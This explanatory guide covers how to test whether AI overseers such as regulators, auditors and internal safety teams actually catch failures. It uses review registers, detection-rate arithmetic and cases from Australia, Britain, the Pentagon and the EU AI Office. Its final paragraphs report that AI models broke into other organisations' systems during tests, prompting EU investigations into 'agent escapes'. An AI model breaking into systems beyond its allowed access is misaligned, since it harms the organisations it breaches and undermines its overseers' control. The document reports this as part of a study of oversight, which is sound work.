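# How to check that AI oversight works: testing regulators, auditors and internal safety audit teams

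## What it means to check that oversight works

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work that regulators, auditors and teams inside companies do to find and correct failures in AI systems and in the firms that build or use them. A regulator may be a city department that enforces a rule on hiring software, or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Auditors are mostly private firms and research groups. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a qualified party systematically examining an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, then vouching that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards.

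Overseers can fail too. Meta-assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that an overseer finds and corrects the failures it is responsible for. It usually comes from an effectiveness review, a formal examination of whether an overseer achieves its purpose rather than whether it followed procedure. Some older fields have permanent institutions for this. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit company accounts, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. AI auditing is a young field. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on audits of whole AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals, and that more than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor would be.

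### Three levels

For example, an employer might use software to score job applicants. The tool and its owner are at the bottom level, where the question is whether the tool works and treats applicants fairly. The employer will usually have an answer, perhaps from the vendor.

Above them is the overseer, either an auditor the employer hires or a public agency that can inspect. It tries to find out whether the employer's answer is true and, if the tool has a fault, whether the employer will fix it.

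Whoever examines the overseer is at the top. They ask how often the tools that an auditor or agency passes as fair really are fair, and whether it would have noticed if they weren't. New York State's Comptroller examined a city agency this way in December 2025 and called its enforcement of New York City's hiring-tool law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

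These levels are roles, and the same institution can fill different ones. For example, an agency might inspect hiring tools itself and also review private auditors' reports. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. In American civil aviation, public bodies take a large part in designing the audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

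Retesting a tool helps to check its overseer only when the result is compared with what the overseer concluded. Suppose a state auditor tests the hiring software and finds that it marks down older applicants. To use that finding as evidence about the city agency, and not just about the software, someone has to compare it with what the agency concluded about the same version.

### Who the overseers are

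Regulators have the strongest powers, since a statute can let them demand documents, impose fines or order a product off the market. They are independent of the companies they watch, though not always of the government that funds them and appoints their boards. Their common weakness is capacity. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) judged that American agencies lacked the capacity to audit algorithms themselves, and cited a 2022 bill that would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts to do so. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU could need hundreds of staff.

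Outside auditors normally cannot compel disclosure, so what they see depends on what the company agrees to show them. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers usually settle access in custom contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can heavily influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The label "third-party audit" is not much help in judging independence, because writers use it differently. Raji and colleagues apply it to any ostensibly independent party engaged to carry out an audit. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, reserve it for organisations with no contract with the developer, and count a consultancy paid by the developer as a second party. To judge independence, readers need to know who chose the auditor and who paid.

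An internal safety audit team consists of AI company staff who check whether the company's safety measures exist and work, separately from the people who run those measures. Such a team can have better access than regulators or outside auditors, but it is less independent than either. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that enforcement of internal audits depends on the goodwill of the organisation that conducts them. The auditors may also share the blind spots of the teams they review, a problem that *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) raises about audit units inside government agencies. This can happen even when everyone is honest, because people who trained in the same place and read the same documents tend to worry about the same things.

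### Four claims about an overseer

Someone defending the city agency might say any of the following:

- The agency exists, and the law lets it inspect hiring tools and fine employers.
- It has thirty inspectors and an adequate budget.
- It inspected every tool on its list, on time, with the approved checklist.
- It finds most of the unfair tools and gets them fixed.

Only the last is a claim about effectiveness. The other three can all be true of an agency that has never caught anything.

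Powers are the easiest to document because they are mostly written down. *Indexing watchdog accountability powers* (Bovens, 2020) presents an index that scores them along three dimensions and applies it to the European Court of Auditors, using secondary sources and a survey of experts. A high score means that a watchdog can hold someone to account, but not that it does. Watchdogs also need resources, because they cannot use their powers without staff. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, 2024), an inquiry into Britain's roughly 90 regulators, reports that even those able to raise their own revenue struggle to hire people with digital skills, because private firms pay more. A fully staffed watchdog can still inspect the wrong things.

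The claim that an overseer followed procedure is the one most often mistaken for evidence that it is effective, because following procedure produces numbers. Sparrow (2008), in *Puzzles of measurement*, lists familiar examples: arrests made, worksites visited, fines collected and containers searched. Officials like these figures to be large and to grow every year. The figures show that people are working hard, but not how much harm the work prevented, which Sparrow thinks an agency that exists to reduce harm should account for.

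*Evaluating the Performance and Accountability of Regulators* describes the Irish central bank's report on the country's banking crisis. The report held bank directors mainly responsible, but it also found weaknesses in regulation and described a financial regulator that had emphasised processes. In 2021 the OECD found a similar emphasis among the bodies that oversee the quality of governments' rule-making. It found that they report mainly on process and on conformity with formal requirements, and that this partly explains why there is little evidence of their own impact.

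*Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It models an agency that can improve its rules through effort, and an overseer that sees only some kinds of effort and can only veto new rules. In this model, oversight can raise the quality of the rules, but it also leads the agency to put too much into the effort the overseer can see and too little into the rest. Similarly, if the state auditor counts the hiring-tool agency's inspections, the agency has a reason to do many short ones and little reason to let an inspector spend three weeks on a vendor's training data.

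Most research on AI auditing also does not show that audits are effective, and the better studies say so. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) set out requirements for audits of robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when conditions change, and asked practitioners about them. Their support shows that practitioners consider the requirements relevant but, as the study acknowledges, does not show that audits using them are any better than audits without them. Stein and colleagues also state that their nine cases do not measure effectiveness directly. They make the plausible assumption that effectiveness follows largely from a good match between the kind of auditor and the conditions of the industry.

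### Coverage, detection and the assurance gap

Effectiveness can be broken into parts, which a small invented example makes easier to see. Suppose employers in a city use 200 hiring tools, of which 40 are unfair to some group of applicants. The agency examines 50 tools, of which 10 are unfair. It reports faults in eight tools, six of them unfair and two sound.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
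|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the tools in scope that the overseer examines at all | 50 of 200, or 25% |
| Detection rate | Share of the real faults in the examined tools that the overseer finds | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| False alarm | A reported fault where none exists | 2 among 40 sound tools, or 5% |

The agency has found six of the city's 40 unfair tools, or 15%. This equals coverage times detection rate because unfair tools are as common among the 50 tools it checked as in the whole city. An agency that picked 50 tools more likely to be unfair would do better than 15%, and one that let employers volunteer would probably do worse. If employers then repair four of the six tools, 10% of the city's unfair tools will have been fixed.

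Coverage applies to kinds of failure as well as to tools. If the checklist has tests for sex and race discrimination but none for age, coverage of age discrimination is zero, however many tools the inspectors check. A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, since an agency that flagged all 50 tools would catch every faulty one.

The assurance gap is the difference between the confidence that people place in oversight and the confidence that current evidence supports. Suppose the city council reads that the agency made 50 inspections and flagged eight tools, and concludes that the agency catches four in five unfair tools. If someone has established that the true figure is 15%, the gap is 65 percentage points. More often, nobody has established the true figure. The agency's files record its inspections and the tools it flagged, but not the unfair tools it missed, because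 it doesn't know about them. Without the true figure, the council's belief is unsupported whether or not it is true, so even a very good overseer can have an assurance gap if nobody has tested it.

### Why silence is hard to read

An overseer's report of no faults looks the same whether there were no faults or the overseer failed to detect them.

A clean result is stronger evidence that a tool is fair when the detection rate is higher. In the example, 42 of the 50 tools came back clean, and four of those were unfair. A tool had a 20% chance of being unfair before the inspection and just under 10% after passing. If the detection rate were 10% and the false alarms stayed the same, the agency would find one unfair tool and pass 47, of which nine, or 19%, would be unfair. The employer would receive the same certificate in both cases, but in the second it would give the public almost no new information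 about whether the tool is fair.

Raji and colleagues describe a real case in which an overseer had staff and ran regular tests but missed one type of failure entirely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested commercial face-recognition systems, but before 2019 it did not measure how their errors differed between demographic groups. So for years its results did not show that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

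Complaints do not reliably reveal problems. Sparrow (2010), in *Invisible harms*, describes problems that mostly stay hidden, sometimes because the perpetrators design them that way and sometimes because victims are unwilling or unable to report them. Bias in hiring software fits this description fairly well, because an applicant sees one rejection and cannot compare it with the thousands of other decisions in which a bias would show up.

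An internal team may also find a fault that the company never discloses. Raji and colleagues point to press reports that Facebook had suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. An outsider who hears nothing from such a team cannot tell whether the product is safe, the team missed a fault, or the company suppressed the finding. Rising numbers are also ambiguous. If the agency flags twice as many tools this year, the tools may have got worse or the inspectors may have got better at finding faults.

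### The regress problem

All of this argues for checking the checker, but whoever does that needs checking too. Confidence in the hiring tool rests on the auditor's finding, which is worth only as much as the auditor's detection rate. Someone else has to examine the auditor to learn that rate, and that examiner has a detection rate as well. The chain must then go on forever, stop at a checker whom nobody has checked, or loop back so that the checkers vouch for each other. None of these seems to justify confidence.

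The question of who will guard the guards is at least as old as Juvenal, and it comes up in practice. Grey wrote *Inquiring into inquiries* (2015) in the week of an official report on failures at Furness Hospital in England and at its regulator, the Care Quality Commission. The regulator had itself been the subject of an independent inquiry in 2012. Grey saw a kind of infinite regress in this, in which people always look for another independent outsider.

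British parliamentarians met the same difficulty when they considered adding another level of oversight. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee had scrutinised seven of the 90 or so regulators in three years, and it recommended a new Office for Regulatory Performance to help Parliament do the job systematically. Charles Randell, a former chair of the Financial Conduct Authority, doubted that the authority would improve by "balancing another turtle on the back of the enormous pile" it already carried. Dame Meg Hillier, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, saw an argument for a new body but worried that existing ones might conclude that watching regulators was no longer their business. If she is right, an extra level can weaken the levels beneath it, and the total amount of checking may hardly rise.

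Inside an organisation, the regress begins a step earlier, with the question "who will audit internal auditors?", which Hartmann and colleagues take from the research literature. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that inspectors general, the officials who investigate American government agencies, could judge whether an agency's internal audit is adequate. One can then ask who will audit the inspectors general.

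## Finding out which effectiveness reviews still take place

Before anyone adds another body to check an overseer, they should find out whether the existing reviews still take place. A statute may require a review every two years when nobody has done one for four, and officials may still cite the requirement as if it were evidence from a completed review. The first task is therefore to draw up a register of every review of the overseer.

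Each entry should give the review's legal basis, its scope, who conducts it, when it last happened, when it is next due, and whether anyone is currently appointed to do it. The legal basis determines who can cancel the review, since a minister can drop a policy alone but only a legislature can repeal a statutory duty. The scope shows whether the reviewers look at effectiveness or at something else. The date of the last review should ideally include both when the reviewers gathered their evidence and when they published, since the two can be a year apart. Appointments should be recorded because a reviewing body can keep its statute, website and secretariat after its last member has left.

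### A register for one regulator

The Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry (2019), usually called the Hayne commission after its leader, Kenneth Hayne, investigated Australia's financial firms and their regulators. Australia splits most financial regulation between the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices how firms treat customers and markets, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. Before proposing anything new, the commission reviewed each existing check on the two regulators.

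The table is a register of the main checks on ASIC. The first four rows show the checks as they stood in 2019. The last row shows the review that Australia created in response to the commission, as it stands in December 2026.

| Review | Legal basis | Scope | Reviewer | Last | Next | Anyone appointed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary scrutiny | ASIC Act | ASIC's activities and annual report | Joint committee of ten members | Yearly | Yearly | Yes |
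| Regulator Performance Framework | Government policy of 2014 | How ASIC deals with firms and the public | ASIC itself | Yearly | Yearly | Yes |
| Audit of accounts | Public finance law | Financial statements | National Audit Office | Yearly | Yearly | Yes |
| Performance audit | Audit law | A topic the auditor selects | National Audit Office | Occasional | No date | Yes |
| Effectiveness and capability assessment | Act of 2021, amended in 2025 | ASIC as a whole, but no single cases | Financial Regulator Assessment Authority | 2022 | By 30 June 2028 | Secretariat only |

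In 2019 several bodies reviewed ASIC every year, but the Hayne commission concluded that none of the existing processes required a regular and systematic review of how well ASIC or APRA did its statutory job. Members of the parliamentary committee had little time to spend on any one topic and did not always have the training to judge technical evidence. Ministers could set priorities but could not be expected to review a regulator's whole operation on a rolling basis. Under the Regulator Performance Framework, ASIC and APRA graded themselves on six indicators. A regulator could have done well on two of them, communicating clearly and not impeding firms unnecessarily, even if it missed most of the misconduct in its industry.

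### How reviews lapse

A review can stop doing its job in several ways, and most of them are legal:

- The legislature stretches the interval, so that reviews continue but further apart.
- The reviewer misses the deadline. The duty stays in force, and outsiders notice only if they compare the due date with what the reviewer has published.
- The reviewing body has no members.
- The law scheduled the review only once. When it is over, the overseer has no next date, although nobody decided to stop reviewing it.
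- The scope leaves out effectiveness. Reviewers turn up on time and examine accounts, paperwork or politeness to business.

Of these lapses, only the missed deadline necessarily breaks a rule, so someone who just checks whether the overseer and its reviewers have complied with the law will overlook the others. The lapses can also happen together, as they did in Australia.

### Australia's Financial Regulator Assessment Authority

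The Hayne commission wanted a permanent, independent body with three part-time members and permanent staff. The body would report on each regulator every two years and have each regulator's capabilities reviewed at least every four years. The earlier Murray Inquiry had recommended annual reviews. Hayne also wanted someone to evaluate both ASIC's enforcement figures and the decisions behind them.

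Parliament created the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) in 2021. The version of the *Financial Regulator Assessment Authority Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023) in force in September 2023 required the FRAA to assess the effectiveness and capability of both regulators once in every two financial years, counting from 1 July 2021. The regulators had to give it the information it requested, but the minister could order it to leave a matter out.

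The Act also barred the FRAA from assessing "only a single case". The word "only" seems to allow it to study a sample of many decisions, which is close to what Hayne had asked for. But the FRAA describes the limit more broadly, as a bar on assessing individual enforcement actions, regulatory decisions and complaints. On that reading, it can only assess the regulators overall.

It delivered its reports on ASIC in 2022 and on APRA in 2023. According to the Australian Treasury's *Effectiveness and capability review of APRA* (2023), the authority found APRA's supervision of pension funds generally effective, but its resolution function, which prepares for fund failures, significantly less developed. It recommended better staffing, data and technology, and more effort to understand the risks in the sector.

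By then the government had decided to hold fewer reviews. *Industry questions reduced ASIC oversight* (Ford, 2023) reported in May that the new budget lengthened the review cycle from two years to five. The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority had begun work only two years earlier. In July all three of its members resigned, and the Australian Treasury gave the longer cycle as the reason. One of them, Fiona Crosbie, had been appointed until 14 September 2026 (Griffiths, 2022, *Financial Regulator Assessment Authority adds new member*), so she left more than three years early. The Treasury promised that the next review of ASIC would start in 2026 and that of APRA in 2027.

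The government put the five-year cycle into a bill in 2023, but Parliament did not enact it until a later bill passed on 27 November 2025. Until then, the Act still required assessments every two financial years, and by its wording, a second pair was due by 30 June 2025. The authority had no panel to carry them out. For more than two years, anyone who looked up the statute could have wrongly concluded that the two-yearly reviews were still taking place.

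The 2025 amendments made the law match existing practice by setting a five-yearly review cycle and removing any requirement for the authority to have members between reviews (Australian Government, 2026). The FRAA now has until 30 June 2028 to assess ASIC and APRA, and must then do so once every five financial years. The government has yet to appoint the new panel, although a secretariat inside the Treasury remains. If the next ASIC report arrives on the last permitted day, nearly six years will have passed since the previous one. The five-year cycle is also longer than either cycle Hayne recommended.

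#### The case for fewer reviews, and the objections

The government's main argument, made in the 2023 bill and quoted by ifa, an Australian trade publication, was that two years did not give ASIC and APRA enough time to respond to findings and carry out recommendations before the next review began. Longer intervals would also let the authority examine each regulator as a whole instead of one aspect of it. Reviews also burden the regulators, and the government later mentioned their cost. The majority of the Senate committee accepted these arguments. *Govt, Green Senators back less oversight of ASIC, APRA*, in Financial Newswire, describes the loss of frequency as balanced by more thorough reviews.

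This argument is partly right. If a regulator needs three years to replace a data system, a reviewer who returns after two will mostly find the same weakness and repeat the same recommendation. But this is a stronger reason to postpone the next set of recommendations than to postpone finding out whether the regulator is catching misconduct. A longer interval also does not by itself make a review deeper. The promised depth depends on the panel's budget, staff and terms of reference, and nobody can judge it until the reports due in 2028 appear.

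The Governance Institute of Australia, whose submission ifa also reported, objected that one round of reviews was too little experience to justify changing the interval. It would have accepted three years at most. The Australian Financial Markets Association argued in *Treasury Laws Amendment (Strengthening Financial Systems and Other Measures) Bill 2025* (2025) that five years is too long given how fast finance and technology change, and that recommendations could be irrelevant by the time anyone acted on them. It also wanted the same panellists to stay on from one review to the next, which is hard to arrange when the panel does not exist between reviews.

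Regulators regularly require firms to review their own governance and capability, and AFMA thought regulators should meet the same standard. The comparison is fair, although AFMA has its own reasons to want these regulators under scrutiny because it represents banks, brokers and other firms in markets they police.

In the dissent that Financial Newswire quoted, opposition senators pointed to the failures of two investment schemes, Shield and First Guardian, in which more than 12,000 Australians lost over $1 billion of retirement savings. These losses make it harder to rely on a judgement of ASIC from 2022. They do not prove that a review in 2024 or 2025 would have helped, especially as the reviewing authority avoids individual cases.

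### Missed deadlines in Britain

The British example concerns reviews of rules rather than regulators, but the lapse is a missed deadline, and the published figure is good practice in interpreting such counts. A British department that proposes a regulation normally prepares an impact assessment, which estimates the costs and benefits. A post-implementation review later examines whether the regulation is working. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent watchdog, scrutinises both.

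The RPC reported in *Lack of government action could be leaving ineffective or out-of-date regulation* (August 2024) that since December 2020 it had published opinions on over 140 impact assessments but had seen only 30 post-implementation reviews. It thought the numbers should have been similar.

The 30 reviews and the 140 proposals concern different regulations, so although 30 is about 21% of 140, the figures don't show that departments skip four reviews in five. Departments usually have about five years after a regulation takes effect to review it. A regulation that went through an impact assessment in early 2021 and took effect that summer would need its review by about the summer of 2026, two years after the RPC counted. Most of the 30 reviews must therefore concern older regulations, from before the count of impact assessments began. Some of the 140 proposals may also never have become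 law.

The number of reviews that departments missed depends on how many fell due between December 2020 and August 2024. Departments completed 75% of them if 40 fell due, but 30% if 100 did. The RPC's comparison uses 140 in place of the missing number, which gives a rough guide only if departments were regulating at about the same rate five years earlier. They may have been, but the post does not show this.

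The committee also complained that the previous government had repeatedly failed to meet its statutory duty to produce and publish these reviews. This is good evidence that departments missed deadlines, but it doesn't show how many deadlines they missed. A register with the review due date for each regulation would make it possible to count them.

About a third of the completed reviews, or roughly ten, recommended revising the regulation, in some cases because it was working well enough that the department wanted to extend it. The RPC inferred that government would revise many more regulations if it reviewed them. This is plausible, but it assumes that the unreviewed regulations resemble the reviewed ones. They may not, because departments may have started with regulations they already knew to be troublesome, or avoided reviewing those regulations.

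### The Pentagon's responsible AI council

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on a lapse inside an AI overseer, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division. The division's job is to help the armed forces follow the department's principles for using AI responsibly. It had set up a Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department could compare experience and settle common problems.

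The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings, according to Military Times. Four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during those months. When GAO reported, the council still had no charter defining its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO considered it "at risk of lapsing again".

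Because the council had no required frequency, it could stop for months without missing a deadline. The "next date" field in its register entry would have been blank all along. GAO recommended a charter that would supply this date, and the department agreed.

Staffing made another lapse more likely. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials did not expect to fill the others while their office was being restructured. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. The department also agreed with GAO's recommendation on staffing.

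GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten of more than 300 projects that use AI. Four said the requirements for their projects did not match the department's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that some of the projects were at an early stage, and that the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions. Results from ten selected projects do not show how common these problems are across the department.

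These findings mostly concern meetings, posts and unfinished tasks, and do not measure how many unsafe or unreliable systems the division catches. GAO's review was not part of a fixed cycle. It was prompted by a provision in a Senate report accompanying the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation bill, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO tracks whether agencies act on its recommendations, and in its report, GAO urged Congress to consider ordering action on two older ones that remained open. This follow-up is narrower than a new review of the division.

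### Article 112 of the EU AI Act as a calendar

The EU wrote the reviews of its AI rules into the AI Act, so you can fill in much of the register before most of them happen. The European Commission conducts every review in the table, and its *Article 112* page gives the full text.

| Paragraph | What the review covers | First due | Repeats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices | Every year | Yes, while the Commission holds delegated powers under the Act |
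| 2 | Changes to high-risk categories, to transparency duties, and to make supervision and governance more effective | 2 August 2028 | Every four years |
| 5 | How the AI Office functions, and whether it needs more powers or resources | 2 August 2028 | No |
| 6 | Standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | 2 August 2028 | Every four years |
| 7 | Voluntary codes of conduct | 2 August 2028 | Every three years |
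| 3 | The whole Act, including the structure of enforcement | 2 August 2029 | Every four years |
| 13 | Enforcement of the Act in its first years | 2 August 2031 | No |

Several of the scheduled reviews will still be producing reports in the 2030s, but the one closest to an effectiveness review of the AI Office, under paragraph 5, happens only once, as does the 2031 assessment of enforcement. The broader reviews of supervision in 2032 and of the whole Act in 2033 could examine the Office again, but the article doesn't require another evaluation of how it functions.

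The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be evaluating itself. It must take into account the findings of the European Parliament, the Council of member states and other relevant bodies, and send its report to the Parliament and the Council. The article requires the Commission to publish its reports on the whole Act and on energy standards, but doesn't require it to publish the one on the AI Office. An outsider who wants to use the 2028 evaluation should therefore ask in advance whether it will be public.

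Under paragraph 4, the review of supervision, held every four years, must pay specific attention to national authorities' money, staff and technology, and to the fines that member states impose. The reviewers could describe all of this fully without estimating what share of unlawful AI systems the authorities find.

#### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force on 27 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. A register drawn up before then needs checking against the new law.

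The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists its changes article by article. The list goes from Article 111 to Article 113, so Article 112 and every date in the table are unchanged.

But the Omnibus also postponed some of the Act's rules, which limits what the reviewers can learn by those dates. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The first reviews are also due on 2 August 2028, when the Commission will have eight months of experience with the hiring rules and none with the product rules. It will have another year of experience with both when the review of the whole Act is due a year later.

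The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role. With some exceptions, the Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. A new clause entitles it to adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure. By the 2028 evaluation, the Office will have had this much larger role for about two years. Paragraph 5 does not provide for another evaluation if the Office falls behind after that.

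### What a lapse does to the last finding

In 2023 the Australian authority judged APRA's supervision of pension funds generally effective. People who cite that finding in December 2026 usually want to know whether the supervision is effective now, and the finding helps them only to the extent that APRA and the funds have stayed the same. Staff leave, funds merge and sell new products, and supervisors change their methods. The longer APRA goes without a new review, the more of these changes may go unexamined.

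Confidence in the finding should therefore fall towards what a sensible person would have believed about APRA without any review, but not to zero. The lapse in reviews is not evidence that APRA has got worse. Unfavourable findings also become less reliable over time. The Pentagon's division had three of its ten posts filled in February 2026, but by December the number may have been six or one.

Suppose the evidence in 2023 justified 80% confidence that a regulator was effective, but so much has changed since then that the same evidence now justifies only 60%. If ministers and the public are still 80% confident, there is an assurance gap of 20 percentage points.

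How fast confidence in a finding should fall depends more on how much has changed than on how many years have passed. The interval between reviews should depend on the same thing. A two-year-old finding about an overseer with stable staff and a slow-moving industry may still be a good guide. A finding about the AI Office from June 2026 would already be a poor guide, because the Omnibus gave the Office new duties in July.

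Anyone who relies on an old review should give its date and list what has happened since. ASIC was last assessed in 2022, so the list for ASIC would have to include the Shield and First Guardian losses.

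## Deciding what would show that oversight is effective

A scheduled review is useful only if the reviewers have decided what would count as failure. The claim that "the regulator is effective" is hard to test because almost any record fits it. The regulator's defenders can attribute a high number of reported faults to its vigilance and a low number to a well-behaved industry. Before seeing the data, reviewers should instead write down claims that evidence could refute.

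A refutable claim specifies the cases it covers, a measure, a number and a date. For the city agency that inspects hiring tools, the claim might be: "Of the unfair tools it examines in 2027, the agency will find at least 60%, and it will wrongly flag no more than 5% of the sound ones." If someone retests a large sample of those tools and finds that the agency caught only 20% of the unfair ones, the claim is false, however many inspections the agency made. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed tool does and how much inspections cost, so the council that funds the agency should choose it before the results are in.

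Sample size matters too. An agency that catches 60% of unfair tools overall would still catch five or fewer out of ten about 37% of the time by chance, so a score of five out of ten is weak evidence either way.

### From resources to reduced harm

Oversight reduces harm through a chain of steps. A regulator needs staff and money to examine companies. The examinations have to reveal faults, somebody has to fix them, and the fixes have to prevent some harm. Each step needs its own measure, because success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

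| Link | A possible measure | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Technical staff in post, against an estimate of the number needed | Whether the overseer could do the job at all | Some staff may do other work, and the estimate may be wrong |
| Activity | Share of companies or systems examined in a year | Coverage | A one-hour check counts the same as a three-week one |
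| Detection | Share of independently known faults that the overseer found | Whether its examinations work | The known faults may be the easy ones |
| Correction | Share of findings that a retest confirms as fixed, and how long the fixes took | Whether findings change anything | An overseer can score well by raising only minor faults |
| Reduced harm | Harm to the people affected, against a similar group without the oversight | Whether the oversight does any good | Harm changes for many other reasons |

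Figures on resources and activity are easy to collect. They can show that an overseer is ineffective, since an agency with nobody who can read code almost certainly evaluates software badly, but they cannot show that it is effective. Figures on correction and harm are closer to what the public cares about, but they take longer to gather and are harder to attribute to the overseer.

### What a count of findings can mean

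Annual reports often give the number of faults an overseer found. Four quantities determine that number, at least on average:

**expected findings = cases in scope × share with a fault × coverage × detection rate**

The overseer controls only coverage and the detection rate, and the same total can come from very different situations. The table shows two invented sectors, each with 1,000 AI systems.

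| | Clean and well watched | Faulty and barely watched |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in scope | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share with a fault | 2% | 40% |
| Coverage | 100% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 25% |
| **Expected findings** | **10** | **10** |
| Faulty systems missed | 10 | 390 |

A minister who sees only the ten findings cannot tell whether the regulator oversees the sector where ten faulty systems remain in use undetected or the one where 390 do.

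Publishing the number of examinations would help a lot. The regulator of the clean sector made 1,000 examinations and found a fault in 1% of them, while the other made 100 and found a fault in 10%. If the findings are genuine, at least 10% of those 100 systems are faulty. If the 100 are also typical of the sector, it contains at least 100 faulty systems, of which the regulator has missed at least 90. The true number missed is 390, but finding that out requires measuring the detection rate, by re-examining past cases or planting known faults.

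Like the earlier calculation for hiring tools, the identity assumes that the examined systems are typical of the rest. It also counts at most one fault per system and leaves out false alarms. The result is an average, so a count of seven or thirteen would not be unusual in either sector.

The identity also shows why a rising count is ambiguous. Findings in the faulty sector would double to 20 if the share of faulty systems rose to 80%, if coverage rose to 20%, or if the detection rate rose to 50%. If the regulator raised both coverage and detection to 50%, it would report 100 findings instead of 10, and newspapers might well call it a crisis. A regulator that expects this reaction has a reason not to look harder, so whoever sets its targets should avoid rewarding either high or low counts.

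### Resources and activity at the EU AI Office

The AI Office has published enough about itself for outsiders to assess its resources and some of its activity, but very little about detection.

Estimates of the relevant staff at the European Commission's AI Office vary by source. Soares (2026) reported in July, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the Office had 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

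*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety team is equal to 24% of that number, and the safety and compliance teams together to 45%, although some compliance staff may work on other parts of the Act. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Even if every new recruit joined one of these two teams, the teams would have 110 people in total.

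The Office is probably short of staff, but these percentages are rough. The 160 is a target for 2030 from a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement. The number of staff also matters less than what they are supposed to cover. Forty specialists might examine five companies thoroughly, but could hardly do the same for thirty. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that also wants active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

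The Office's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. As Christoph explains, it can now demand documents, evaluate a model directly (with access to its source code if necessary), and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical dialogues with companies as the Office's preferred first step. A count of formal measures will therefore understate how much the Office does, and outsiders can't easily judge its informal work.

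The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but the first requests must have gone out earlier, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

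In some of the requests, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the relevant developers it covered.

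In October the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

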